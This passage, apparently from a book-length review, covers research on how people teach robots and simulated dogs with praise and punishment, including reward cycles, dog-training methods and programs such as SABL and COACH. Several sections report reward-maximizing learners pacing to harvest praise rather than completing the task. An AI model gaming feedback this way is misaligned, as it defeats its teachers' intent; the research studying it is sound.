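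A loop like this one, which returns to its starting point with a net gain in reward, is a *positive reward cycle*. Ng, Harada and Russell described the problem in 1999. But a loop with a net gain isn't always the learner's best choice. With a penalty of 0.8, each round trip still brings in a net 0.1, but pacing forever is worth only about 0.53, so the dog goes in. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the loop must be worth more than the target behavior. They prove that when such a loop exists, no reward-maximizing learner can learn the task from a fixed pattern of feedback, because the learner by definition settles on the most valuable policy, which isn't the target policy.

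Whether the dog in the example falls into a loop also depends on the discount rate. Below about 0.72, the next forward step is worth too little for the dog to go back for it. The robot in the French quiz could not fall into a loop because its program had no term for what happens next.

An action-signaling dog learns the right action from the same feedback. Suppose it can only go in or step back on the last tile, and at first thinks each is equally likely to be correct. If it steps back and gets −0.25, the probability that it should go in rises to 0.62 under the formula. If it then goes in and gets 1, the probability rises to 0.92. Any penalty for stepping back, however small, makes going in more likely to be correct. The praise it gets for stepping forward from the previous tile is evidence about what to do on that tile, so it gives the dog no reason to go back there.

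The two kinds of learner therefore need different teaching. If people think of the learner as reward-maximizing, they should avoid positive reward cycles, or remove them once the learner exploits them. If they think of it as action-signaling, they have no reason to avoid such cycles.

### Feedback on single steps

The experiments used a square of nine tiles. A cartoon dog started at the bottom left, and the house was at the top right. The path ran up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles were garden. To reach the house without entering the garden, the dog had to go up twice and then right twice.

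In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited online each saw 24 dogs of different colors, and each dog took one step. Together the steps covered every possible move on the board. After each step, the participant moved a slider that ran from "a mild but uncomfortable shock" to "a few delicious treats", with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

Whether a loop through the garden is rewarding overall depends on how many praises make up for a scolding, so Ho and colleagues asked participants what the dog would prefer. For example, 35 of the 39 said it would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, but they were evenly split over a shock followed by a biscuit. Going by these answers, 36 of the 39 had produced at least one positive reward cycle. Ho and colleagues also calculated how a far-sighted, reward-maximizing dog, with a discount rate of 0.99, would respond to each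 person's feedback. In 38 cases it would have gone round in a loop, so the cycles would have spoiled the lesson.

In the most informative loop, the dog goes up twice and right once along the path, down twice through the garden, and left to the start. A teacher who only signals right and wrong would reward the three steps along the path, punish the two into and through the garden, and reward the last one for leaving it. On average, participants' feedback for these six steps added up to +1.20.

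Experiment 1b tested whether people use treats and shocks as incentives but words as messages, a difference that a scale combining both could hide. Half of the 80 new participants used a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit), and half used a purely verbal one, from a harsh scolding to strong praise. Positive reward cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people with the physical scale and 35 of the 40 with the verbal scale.

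This is weaker evidence against the reinforcement hypothesis than it looks from the numbers. Each dog took one step and disappeared, so a person who believed firmly in incentives could praise 24 different dogs for one step each without giving any of them a loop to exploit. The loops exist only when someone puts the answers together afterward. Participants knew that each dog was supposed to learn the whole task, but nothing in the set-up prompted them to think about what it would do next.

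### State training

Only some participants gave feedback as the communication hypothesis predicts. When Ho and colleagues grouped people by the similarity of their answers, 15 of the 39 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house, and punished it for stepping onto any garden tile, which neither hypothesis had predicted. Ho and colleagues call this pattern *state training*, because the feedback depends on where the dog ends up, not on whether the step brings it closer to the goal. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups.

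Most of these people understood the task, since 11 of the 16 had mentioned the house when asked beforehand what the dog should learn. They may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path before teaching it to go to the house. Or they may have assumed that the dog, like them, divided the world into path and garden, and would apply feedback about one path tile to every path tile. In their first report of the experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues leaned toward the second explanation, that teachers expect the learner to share their categories.

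State training is even worse for a reward-maximizing dog. If stepping back along the path earns 1 instead of losing 0.25, pacing in the example is worth 10. State training isn't good for an action-signaling dog either, because a dog on the tile next to the house that gets equal praise for going in and for stepping back can't tell which is correct. State training therefore counts against the reinforcement hypothesis, but it fits the communication hypothesis only if "communication" includes messages other than "that was the correct action", such as "you're allowed to be there". A robot that interpreted feedback as one of these messages would misinterpret the other.

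The size of the group depends somewhat on the method. With a different measure of similarity, the 2015 analysis put 17 people in each of the two large groups. It found only one participant whose feedback looked like incentives for a reward-maximizing learner.

### Praise for a dog that improves

Teachers might praise generously at first and cut back once the learner knows what to do, which could eventually remove the cycles. In Experiment 2a, 37 people taught one dog for eight "days" of up to six steps each. Ho and colleagues had programmed all the dog's movements in advance, but participants believed they were teaching it. The dog wandered at first, improved, did the task perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the six-step loop through the garden on day eight. Participants judged its ability very accurately from day to day.

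Praise for the steps along the path faded slowly and still averaged about 0.65 on the last day. The six-step loop earned an average total of +0.67. Ho and colleagues report in the 2015 paper that 24 of the 37 participants gave the loop a net reward, a clear majority but a much smaller one than in the first experiment, where nearly all participants did.

People may need to see more than two perfect days before they stop praising a dog. In Ho and colleagues' Experiment 2b, 41 people saw seven perfect days in a row before the dog walked the loop on day 12. By then, praise for steps along the path had fallen to about 0.43, still above zero. Feedback for the loop averaged +0.19, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

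Ho and colleagues read these results as further support for communication, since teachers never stopped rewarding the steps along the way. The arithmetic of the dog by the house suggests another possible reading. A teacher of a reward-maximizing learner does not need to cut those rewards to zero. If the punishment for stepping back is 0.25 and the reward for entering the house is still 1, a forward reward of 0.43 is already low enough for the dog to go in. People who reduced their praise over 12 days could therefore have been moving slowly toward feedback that works as an incentive. Ho and colleagues point out that other loops may still have given a net reward on day 12, and that anyone trying to remove them could have cut the rewards quickly, until even a mild punishment outweighed them. The second point is a good one, but a teacher whose dog has done nothing wrong for a week has little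 reason to cut rewards quickly.

### Learners that exploit the praise

The strongest evidence comes from Experiments 3a to 3c, in which the learners actually learned. In each experiment, 180 participants taught a learner for ten days of at most ten steps each. Some taught an action-signaling learner and others a reward-maximizing one, without knowing which kind they had.

Ho and colleagues made two versions of the action-signaling learner. One started with equal probabilities for all 2,592 possible policies for the board. The other was limited to the 398 policies that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral in itself. They also made four versions of the reward-maximizing learner. Two were *model-free* and learned by trial and error, much as the cleaning robot did. The other two were *model-based*. They had a map of how the tiles connected and could plan a route as soon as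 the rewards changed. One learner of each kind started with no expectations about rewards, and the other started with high expected rewards for untried moves, which made it explore more.

Ho and colleagues first had a computer play the teacher, to check that ten days was long enough to teach all of these learners. When the computer punished the learner for entering the garden or walking backward, and gave a large reward only for reaching the house, all six versions learned the task. When it rewarded every correct step, mainly the action-signaling versions learned it. A person who doesn't know what kind of learner she has would therefore do well to reward it only for finishing the task.

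In Experiment 3a, both the action-signaling and the reward-maximizing dogs learned to stay on the path, but only the action-signaling dogs reliably went into the house. The reward-maximizing dogs typically walked back and forth on the path and collected praise. Their human teachers watched this for days and did not cut the rewards that kept it going. Teachers gave reward-maximizing dogs about as much for the steps along the way as they gave action-signaling dogs. Among the reward-maximizing dogs, the model-based ones were the best at exploiting praise, and teachers gave them slightly more than the model-free ones.

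These dogs took a random step one time in five, which might have hidden the problem. In Experiment 3b they always did what they currently thought best, and the result was much the same. Experiment 3c restored the random steps and replaced the dog with Alex, a four-year-old with muddy shoes who has to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet. The feedback ranged from harsh scolding to high praise. People again taught the action-signaling learners more successfully, and again did not reduce praise more for the others.

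Some reward-maximizing learners did reach the goal, especially model-free ones, but Ho and colleagues point out that these learners succeeded because they were worse at maximizing reward. They settled into the first rewarding habit they found and never discovered that pacing brought more reward. This may help explain why nearly all of Sophie's teachers succeeded, even though Sophie's program was a reward-maximizing one. Sophie was model-free and had a discount rate of 0.75. At that rate, pacing in the example is worth about 1.14, hardly more than going into the house.

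### Why a comment may be more useful than a payment

People prefer a way of teaching that fails with reward-maximizing learners, which seems odd given how well dogs and children learn from rewards. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) argue that the preference makes sense if the learner can interpret the teacher's actions.

The argument starts from the difference between a reward, such as the taste of honey, and the value of an action that leads to one, such as walking to a shop that sells honey. A teacher often knows the value of an action when the learner doesn't. She can try to get the learner to act on this knowledge by rewarding each step, but each reward also raises the value of any action that lets the learner go back and earn it again. She then has to find these actions and punish them enough to offset the added value. A computer can work out suitable punishments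 for a whole board in advance, but a person responding to one step at a time can hardly be expected to.

If the learner takes the feedback as information about value, the teacher avoids this problem, and the learner can also infer things the feedback didn't directly address. Ho and colleagues give the example of a mother who scolds a toddler for climbing onto a chair. From the chair he could reach the counter, which has a shiny object on it that she knows is a butcher's knife. A child who asks himself why she objects can work out that the counter and the shiny object are probably forbidden too, though she mentioned neither. He also has no reason to suspect that the refrigerator is forbidden, since it is just as close but plays no part in his plan. A learner that only tallies punishments would need some other way to distinguish the counter from the refrigerator.

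The theory describes how people ought to teach and learn. Much of the evidence for it comes from experiments in which children imitate an action or infer someone's goal, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that hardly anyone had tested the same abilities with reward and punishment.

Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Punishment*, have since tested part of this idea in four experiments. They found that people expect a punishment that imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that does, provided it gets the message across, and in some situations prefer it. People also looked for the message in a punishment and expected learning to depend on how easy that message was to infer. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, conclude from this work that people respond to punishment as a signal to interpret.

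These findings concern how people think punishment works between people. If they carry over to robots, they explain how someone can scold a robot without believing that it minds. The teacher only has to believe that the robot can work out what the scolding was for. For most learning robots, that belief is at least as mistaken as believing that the robot minds.

### From cartoon dogs to robots

None of the learners in these experiments looked like a robot or was called one. Ho and colleagues explain in the 2015 paper that they chose dogs because people are familiar with dogs, unlike robots, and don't assume that dogs are capable of sophisticated thinking, as they would with a child. Adults in the experiment by Herberg and colleagues stopped smiling, pointing and making deliberate mistakes when they taught a computer, presumably because they thought it would not understand these cues. They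 might also stop using praise as a message when they teach a computer.

The similar results for dogs and for Alex make this less likely. If people send messages to a dog as readily as to a four-year-old, they may send them to almost anything that appears to learn. But the comparison is loose, because the dog and the child appeared in separate experiments with different stories and scales. Both are also living things that people are used to praising.

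Engineers' experience with machines is more direct evidence. According to Ho and colleagues in the 2017 paper, standard reward-maximizing programs have done poorly in several studies with human trainers, partly because people create positive reward cycles and partly because they stop giving feedback once the machine seems to have learned. The 2019 paper adds that programs designed to read feedback as a signal have been easier to teach. This fits the communication hypothesis, but a program can be easier to teach for many reasons, so its success doesn't show what its teachers believed.

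The argument's weak point is its claim about what the teachers believed. Ho and colleagues infer those beliefs from the feedback, but several other beliefs and motives would lead to the same feedback.

A teacher may think that the dog wants treats but doesn't plan ahead. Such a dog would never walk away from the house to be praised for coming back, so a teacher who pictures it this way could use rewards and punishments as incentives and still produce cycles. The answers to the questions about what dogs prefer don't rule this out, because they show that people think a dog would welcome a certain sequence of scolding and praise, but not that they think it would plan for one.

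A teacher may also intend rewards as incentives and fail to notice the loop. Ho and colleagues mention that people who understand reinforcement learning often make this mistake, which isn't evidence that these experts think their programs can read messages.

People also reward and punish for reasons that have little to do with teaching. They may praise a dog to keep its spirits up, or because they feel that a good step deserves it. They may care how they look. According to *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action*, people deciding whether to punish someone consider what observers will infer about their values and motives. A participant who knows that researchers will read her answers may not want to give a cartoon dog electric shocks for walking in the wrong direction, and weak punishments keep the total reward for a cycle positive. General leniency can't be the full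 explanation, since participants in Experiment 1a used reward and punishment about equally. But they could have punished the dog harshly for entering the garden and mildly for other mistakes.

Experiment 3 provides some evidence against these alternatives. A teacher who had overlooked the loop, or thought the dog would not look for one, would probably have changed something after seeing the dog pace on the path day after day, especially with a bonus at stake. The communication hypothesis predicts that she would not change anything if she was still trying to convey the same message. But she might also have had no idea why the dog was pacing and kept doing what usually works.

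If people give the same feedback to dogs and children, and to learners that understand it and learners that exploit it, the feedback may reflect a habit of teaching more than any belief about the particular learner. Explaining how a robot works would then help less than one might hope. The two hypotheses also partly overlap. As Ho and colleagues note, a reward easily signals "correct" because it is pleasant, and hardly anyone would use a shock to mean "well done".

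### Rewards specified in advance

People praise or scold a robot one action at a time, during the lesson. They might think more like engineers if they had to decide beforehand what to reward the robot for. In *Enabling End Users to Program Robots Using Reinforcement Learning*, Ayalew, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 409 people program a simulated household robot for tasks such as bringing someone coffee or moving toys out of the kitchen. About a third had any programming experience, and fewer than one in ten knew anything about reinforcement learning.

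Each person used one of four interfaces, all based on colored blocks that snap together. In one conventional interface, the user lists actions for the robot to carry out in order, and in the other, the user writes if-then rules. Only the remaining two interfaces involved rewards. In these, the user gives each goal a high, medium or low priority, which the program converts to a reward of 5, 3 or 1. The program then calculates the policy that collects the most reward. In the full version, the user must also list the actions the robot may take and the features of the home it should track. In the goals-only version, the program fills these in. Ayalew and colleagues avoided asking users for numerical rewards because even experts find it hard to choose good ones.

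People wrote correct programs 72% of the time with the list of actions, 68% with the rules, 60% with goals only and 51% with the full version. Ayalew and colleagues then counted the errors made by people who had submitted incorrect programs with the two reward-based interfaces, and one person could make several errors.

| Error | Full version (53 people) | Goals only (50 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out necessary features or actions | 26 | does not apply |
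| Set a goal for each step instead of the end result | 20 | 17 |
| Did not put the goals in a clear order of priority | 12 | 15 |
| Set a goal that did not fit what the robot can perceive | 12 | 10 |

Six people in the goals-only group also used the word "and" incorrectly when they combined goals.

The mistakes about perception clearly show a mismatch between users' mental model of the robot and how it works. This robot perceives only the room it is in and remembers nothing about the others. To get all the toys out of the kitchen, a user has to describe a result the robot can check, which is that it is standing in the kitchen and there are no toys there. People don't naturally describe a finished job that way, because they can remember where they put things.

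Setting a goal for each step resembles praising a dog for each step, and it can cause similar problems. If holding the coffee is a goal with the same priority as delivering it, a reward-maximizing robot may gain nothing by putting the cup down. Ayalew and colleagues report that participants' mistakes often made the robot stand still or do something strange. Communication is a less convincing explanation here, though, because the tutorial explained that the robot would pursue the goals, and participants weren't responding to anything the robot had just done. People are used to giving instructions as a series of steps, as in a recipe, and some may have filled in the goals the same way.

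The study's results on incentives are also more encouraging than those of the dog experiments. Most programs in the goals-only version were correct, so people without training can often say what they want a reward-maximizing robot to achieve if the interface lets them specify the result. They didn't have to choose the size of a penalty, which the dog's owner got wrong. Ayalew and colleagues suggest that future versions let users add rewards and punishments on the spot and watch the robot's plan change. The people who taught the pacing dogs could also see the behavior change after their feedback, but they couldn't see the plan behind it.

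## Training robots as one trains a dog: shaping, fading praise and silence

Ho and colleagues used cartoon dogs because most people have some idea of how to train a dog. The same familiarity lies behind the claim that people spontaneously treat robots like pets, and the separate claim that engineers can make robots easier to teach by borrowing methods from dog trainers. Either could be true without the other. For example, someone who would never think of praising a robot vacuum cleaner might still teach it well after learning a dog trainer's method.

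The two claims can conflict because dog owners and professional trainers teach differently. According to Kaplan and Oudeyer's patent *Training of autonomous robots*, owners usually teach a dog to sit by repeating "sit" while pushing its rear down. The dog hears the word several times while it is still standing, so it can't tell which position the word refers to. Professionals teach the behavior first and add the word afterward. A teacher who treated a robot like her own dog might therefore make the same mistake as most owners.

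### Shaping, luring and clicker training

*Shaping* means rewarding successive approximations to a target behavior. A trainer who wants a dog to spin clockwise first rewards any turn of the head to the right. Once the dog does this reliably, she withholds the reward until it turns its body too, and she keeps raising the standard until only a full circle earns a reward. AZA and AAZK's *Training Terms* (2016), a glossary for zookeepers, gives the example of a bald ibis learning to stay in one place during feeding. The keeper first rewards a two-second stay, and later only longer ones.

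*Luring* means guiding an animal with something it wants. A keeper who needs to weigh a deer can put food on the scale. Luring works well with dogs, but Kaplan and Oudeyer consider it suitable only for teaching positions and very simple movements.

In *clicker training*, the trainer uses a small device that makes a sharp click. She first clicks and gives the animal food 20 to 50 times, until the sound alone excites it. She can then shape a behavior by clicking at the exact moment the animal does something closer to what she wants, saving the food for the finished behavior. Then she adds the command word and tests whether the animal responds to it correctly. Psychologists call the food a primary reinforcer and the click a secondary one, because the click gets its value from the food.

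There is little evidence that the click itself helps animals learn, although the patent describes clicker training as one of the most efficient methods for many species. *How clicker training works* (2019) reviews five studies that compared a click-like signal plus food with food alone, and only one found that the animals learned faster with the signal. In *The click is not the trick*, Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues call the evidence that clickers work better for dogs "largely anecdotal". These doubts don't apply to shaping, which a trainer can do with food alone.

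### Dog training as a method for robots

Engineers have tried shaping on robots since at least the 1990s. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes how a trainer taught a mobile robot several tasks by gradually modifying one built-in behavior with well-timed rewards.

In 2002, Kaplan and colleagues adapted clicker training to AIBO, Sony's robot dog. AIBO had many built-in behaviors, some of which it almost never performed. The researchers first tried waiting until the robot happened to do what they wanted and then naming that behavior, but this took too long with many behaviors to name. They needed a way to lead the robot toward the rare ones.

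In their version, the word "good" replaces the click, and a pat on the head or the word "Bravo" replaces the food. The patent gives the example of teaching AIBO to dig. The robot sits down, and the trainer says "good" because it has to sit to dig. AIBO then tries behaviors close to sitting. It pushes with both front legs, and the trainer says nothing. It lifts its left front leg as if to wave, which is closer to digging, so she says "good" again. When it digs, she says "Bravo" and then the command word. The robot has not yet determined whether the word refers to digging or to the whole sequence of sitting, waving and digging. When it next hears the command, it performs the whole sequence, and if no "Bravo" follows, it tries shorter sequences.

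"Good" works on AIBO because its program makes it try similar behaviors after hearing the word. But behaviors that the program treats as similar may not seem similar to the trainer. The program uses a map of which behaviors can follow one another, and Kaplan and Oudeyer acknowledge that different trainers may see the same transition very differently. For example, a trainer who thinks of waving as a greeting would not say "good" when the robot waves if she is teaching it to dig. The inventors prefer to solve this by making a transition more likely whenever the trainer has approved of it, so that the map gradually comes to match her view.

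In *Teaching Robots Like Dogs*, Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2026) borrowed luring from dog training. One person gives a four-legged robot a spoken command with a gesture, such as pointing and saying "go there", while a second person guides the robot with a rod. The robot already knows how to walk to any given point, so it needs no motivation to follow the rod. Its program then practices in a simulated copy of the scene and learns to predict the rod's position from the words and gesture, so the robot no longer needs the rod after training.

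The simulation replays the recorded commands, and about half the time it waits until the robot has reached its current goal before giving the next command, as a patient handler would. With less than an hour of recordings, the robot succeeded in 97.15% of trials on six tasks, including jumping over a box and zigzagging between tires. Those trials took place in the reconstructed scenes, but the real robot also completed an obstacle course five times in a row. The robot succeeded only about 20% of the time with speech alone or gesture alone.

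Yoon and colleagues also tried the system with three new people. Because people gesture differently, the robot's average success rate with them was only 73% at first. It rose to 95% after about four and a half minutes of extra recordings from each person. This shows that the robot can adapt to new users, but the method requires motion-capture equipment and a second person with a rod. Yoon and colleagues don't describe the new users as beginners. They also told people how to teach, so the experiment cannot show how people would teach without instructions.

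Other researchers have proposed dog training as a general source of ideas. In *Who's a Good Robot?!*, Paci, Tiddi and colleagues (2023) argue that current ways of teaching robots are unintuitive and make users adapt to how the robot learns. Their framework, FETCH-R, is a guide for researchers designing teaching interactions inspired by dog training, not a test of teachers. Schrage-Prent, Preciado Vanegas and Baraka (2024) followed with *Interactive Robot Programming Inspired by Dog Training*, a five-page exploratory study meant more to try out an idea than to establish that it works. In *Towards Engaging Teaching Interfaces for Mobile Robots*, Bhandari, Sero and colleagues (2025), including Preciado Vanegas and Baraka, address the broader problem of making teaching enjoyable for non-experts.

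Engineers can build robots that learn from shaping or luring. The patent, FETCH-R and the work by Yoon and colleagues do not show whether untrained people find these methods easier than a joystick or a pair of buttons. To find out, researchers would have to let beginners try both kinds of teaching and compare the results.

### What silence means

When the trainer said nothing about AIBO's push with both legs, the robot correctly took her silence to mean "try something else". But silence can also mean that the learner is right. Matthew Taylor, who worked on several of the experiments below, contrasts two cases in Geere's *How to train your robot*. A dog trainer may withhold a treat when the dog does something wrong, so getting nothing means "wrong". A professor grading a test may mark only the mistakes, so an unmarked answer is right.

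Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, turned this observation into a model that a robot can use. The teacher first judges whether an action was correct, and with probability ε she gets this wrong. If she thinks it was correct, she stays silent with probability μ₊ and otherwise rewards it. If she thinks it was incorrect, she stays silent with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes it. The chance of silence is therefore

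P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε) μ₊ + ε μ₋

P(silence | incorrect) = ε μ₊ + (1 − ε) μ₋

Suppose Ana and Ben each teach a robot that can move in four directions, only one of which is correct. Both misjudge one move in ten, so ε is 0.1. Ana usually rewards correct moves and ignores incorrect ones, so her μ₊ is 0.1 and her μ₋ is 0.9. Ben usually punishes incorrect moves and ignores correct ones, so his μ₊ is 0.9 and his μ₋ is 0.1. Before the robot moves, each direction has a 25% chance of being correct. The robot moves left, and the teacher says nothing.

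| Teacher | Chance of silence if left is correct | Chance of silence if left is incorrect | Probability that left is correct, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who mostly rewards | 0.18 | 0.82 | 7% |
| Ben, who mostly punishes | 0.82 | 0.18 | 60% |
| Someone who nearly always responds (μ₊ = μ₋ = 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 25% |

For Ana, the last figure is 0.25 × 0.18 divided by (0.25 × 0.18 + 0.75 × 0.82). Her silence is evidence that the robot should try another direction, while Ben's is evidence that it should go left again. Their praise means the same thing, because in this model both teachers are nine times as likely to give a reward after a correct move as after an incorrect one. So a robot can interpret a teacher's praise correctly and still misread her silence.

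If Ana's robot assumes that its teacher is like Ben, it will go left again after her first silence. After a second silence, it will put the probability that left is correct at 87%. Ana means to withhold approval, but each silence makes the robot more confident in its mistake.

Loftin and colleagues wrote two programs based on the model. SABL must be given the teacher's strategy in advance. I-SABL infers it during the lesson from cases where earlier rewards and punishments have already shown what is correct. If the teacher has often been silent after mistakes in those cases, the program treats her silence elsewhere as a sign of a mistake.

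In tests of the programs, students and amateur dog trainers taught an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds from one of 12 places, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The first experiment compared SABL with two programs that treated feedback as a number to maximize. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, and the other two did so in 17% and 19%. This version of SABL was designed for teachers who respond equally often to correct and incorrect moves, so it ignored silence, and its results don't show whether interpreting silence helps. The second experiment tested that by comparing SABL with I-SABL. I-SABL learned the whole task in 50% of sessions, and SABL did so in 23%. Most of the teachers in that experiment had trained dogs, and people with that experience often withhold rewards instead of punishing.

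*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) reports how often people used each strategy. In the 227 sessions from the two experiments, teachers mostly rewarded in 125, responded to correct and incorrect moves alike in 93, mostly punished in six, and rarely responded at all in three. In three later experiments, paid online workers mostly punished in only four of 519 sessions. Ben is therefore a rare kind of teacher, at least in a simple game with reward and punishment buttons. In practice, a robot usually has to decide whether silence means "wrong" or nothing in particular.

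### Dogs, robots, snakes and arrows

The later experiments also directly tested whether people treat robots like pets. The task stayed the same, but the learner appeared as a dog chasing a rat, a robot chasing a battery, a snake chasing a bird, or an arrow chasing a square. Loftin and colleagues expected people to punish a dog less than an object or a less popular animal.

| Learner's appearance | Sessions | Rewarded and punished | Mostly rewarded |
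|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 178 | 85% | 14% |
| Robot | 213 | 88% | 10% |
| Snake | 76 | 84% | 9% |
| Arrow | 52 | 83% | 12% |

The difference between the dog and the robot was not statistically significant. But people also treated an arrow like a dog, and hardly anyone thinks of an arrow as a pet, so this doesn't show that they treated the robot as a dog in particular. They seem to have had a general way of using the two buttons. Buttons are a crude measure, because people might speak very differently to a dog and an arrow while pressing the same keys. The robot was also only a picture on a screen.

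The teacher's background seems to matter more than the learner's appearance. In the first experiment with volunteers, people with more experience of training dogs were more likely to rely on rewards, which may be partly because the researchers recruited some volunteers from a group devoted to positive reinforcement. Among the online workers, those with dog-training experience relied on rewards about as often with the robot as with the dog. Those without it seemed to rely on rewards more often with the dog, perhaps out of sympathy, but this evidence is weak. People relied on rewards in 24% of sessions when the dog cried out after punishment, compared with 8% to 15% when it made no sound. Sympathy may explain this too, though these differences were not significant either.

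There is some evidence here that people who have trained pets apply the same habits to robots, but little that people in general treat robots like pets. Kaplan and Oudeyer mention a similar case among owners of AIBO, which was programmed to take an interest in red objects. A few owners used red objects to lure it around. These owners had bought a robot that looked like a dog, so they are a poor guide to how people would treat an industrial arm.

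### Praise that depends on how the learner has been doing

The meaning of a teacher's silence can also change during a lesson. In about 7% of sessions in the first volunteer experiment, teachers mostly gave rewards at first but were also punishing mistakes by the end. Loftin and colleagues suggest that these teachers wanted to protect what the dog had learned. Their model can't represent this change because it treats μ₊ and μ₋ as constant.

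Teachers also praise less as the learner improves, as Ho and colleagues found with their cartoon dogs. They may be getting tired or comparing each action with what the learner usually does. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested the second explanation by showing people the same action from dogs with different histories.

Participants had to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing the green ones. The researchers told them the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each dog behaved in its usual way for two runs, but on the third, every dog took the alright dog's detour. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50, and the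 important rating was for the first step of the third run.

On average, people gave this step +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright, and −10.8 if it had been good, so they praised the step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. They disagreed about the bad dog. The median was +24, so at least half of them praised the step warmly, while the rest gave it slightly negative feedback on average. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

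They argue that a quantity from reinforcement learning, the *advantage function*, is a good model of this kind of feedback:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Here π is the learner's current policy, and Q^π(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following π. V^π(s) is the average of these values over the actions available in s, weighted by how often the learner takes each one. The advantage is therefore how much better or worse an action is than what the learner usually does in that state.

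Suppose crossing the green tiles is worth 2, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10, and that each dog takes its usual route 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. For the bad dog, V = 0.9 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 2.6, so the detour has an advantage of 6 − 2.6 = 3.4.

| Dog's usual route | V | Advantage of the detour | Average feedback in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
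| Across the green tiles (bad) | 2.6 | +3.4 | +9.8 |
| The detour (alright) | 6.0 | 0 | −18.3 |
| The shortest permitted route (good) | 9.4 | −3.4 | −10.8 |

The last two columns use different scales, so only the signs and the order are comparable. The advantage has the same sign as people's feedback for the bad dog and the good dog, but it doesn't fit the alright dog, which was behaving as it always had and should have received about zero. People punished it at least as much as they punished the good dog. Perhaps they wanted it to hurry and were losing patience after it had taken the same detour three times. If so, they were comparing its behavior with the goal as well as with its past behavior, and the advantage function only covers the comparison with past behavior.

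The function accounts for two things that animal trainers do on purpose. One is shaping, in which a trainer first rewards a partial success and later stops rewarding it or even punishes it. The other is letting praise fade. In the example, the shortest route has an advantage of 7.4 for the bad dog but only 0.6 for the good dog, and the good dog's figure would fall to zero if it always took that route. The praise that Ho and colleagues measured did not fall that far.

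### When a program treats the praise as a fixed reward

A program that treats each piece of feedback as the permanent worth of an action can unlearn a behavior when praise for it fades. Suppose the owner of the bad dog gives it 3.4 for the detour and 7.4 for the shortest route, then reduces her praise for the shortest route to 0.6 as the dog learns to take it. A program that stores only the latest figure for each route now has 3.4 for the detour and 0.6 for the shortest route, so it goes back to the detour.

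MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. They used TAMER, a program by Knox and Stone that predicts how much reward a person will give for each action and chooses the action with the highest prediction. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. They first used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay near the ball, then taught it to drive toward the cylinder. When they showed it both, it correctly stayed still, but after they gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. TAMER had predicted much more reward for staying, so it lowered that prediction below the one for driving.

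Their own program, COACH, uses the feedback in place of the advantage. After each action it changes its policy by

Δθ = α f ∇ log π(a | s)

The numbers θ determine the policy, α is the learning rate, and f is the teacher's feedback. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Under COACH, any positive f makes the action more likely, even if it is much smaller than earlier praise, and silence leaves θ unchanged. This suits a teacher who has stopped praising because the robot has learned, but it suits Ana less well because she uses silence to mean "wrong".

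The TurtleBot learned five behaviors with COACH, each in under two minutes. The trainer taught one of them by luring, first teaching the robot to follow the ball, then using the ball to lead it to the cylinder and giving it a large reward. Afterward the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviors but failed at this one and at another that combined two separately taught skills. The trainer was one of the paper's co-authors, who knew how COACH learned and what feedback would help it. The demonstration shows that a robot can benefit from a dog trainer's techniques, but not that an untrained person would use them.

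Loftin and colleagues' experiments on silence and MacGlashan and colleagues' on changing praise are now about a decade old. Later work has mostly developed the programs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) also substitutes feedback for the advantage, but allows the teacher a little over a second to react, where MacGlashan and colleagues allowed a fifth of a second. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a version of COACH settles on a stable policy if the teacher's feedback equals the advantage exactly. The proof relies on the fact that the advantages of a learner's actions average zero when weighted by how often it takes them, so feedback on later steps does not on average distort what it learns about earlier ones. The average feedback of −18.3 for the alright dog suggests that real teachers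 don't meet this condition.

These papers use the finding about how people give feedback as a starting point for their mathematics. The survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) likewise describes it as an assumption on which COACH is built. Researchers also still cite Loftin and colleagues' work on silence, for example in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

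To give exactly the right feedback, a teacher would need to know the learner's policy, but she can only estimate it from what she has seen. MacGlashan and colleagues propose studying how people's idea of the policy differs from the real one. For example, if the owner of the dog on the green tiles still thinks of it as a bad dog after it has learned the shortest route, she will give a detour feedback of +3.4 when its advantage is −3.4, and COACH will make the detour more likely.

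## What teachers expect a robot to infer from examples

A teacher who gives a robot examples has to judge how far it will *generalize*, meaning apply what it learned to cases she never taught. She can't show it every cup in every position, so she has to decide when it has seen enough. People have plenty of practice making this decision when they teach other people, who often need very few examples.

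### Why two examples can be enough

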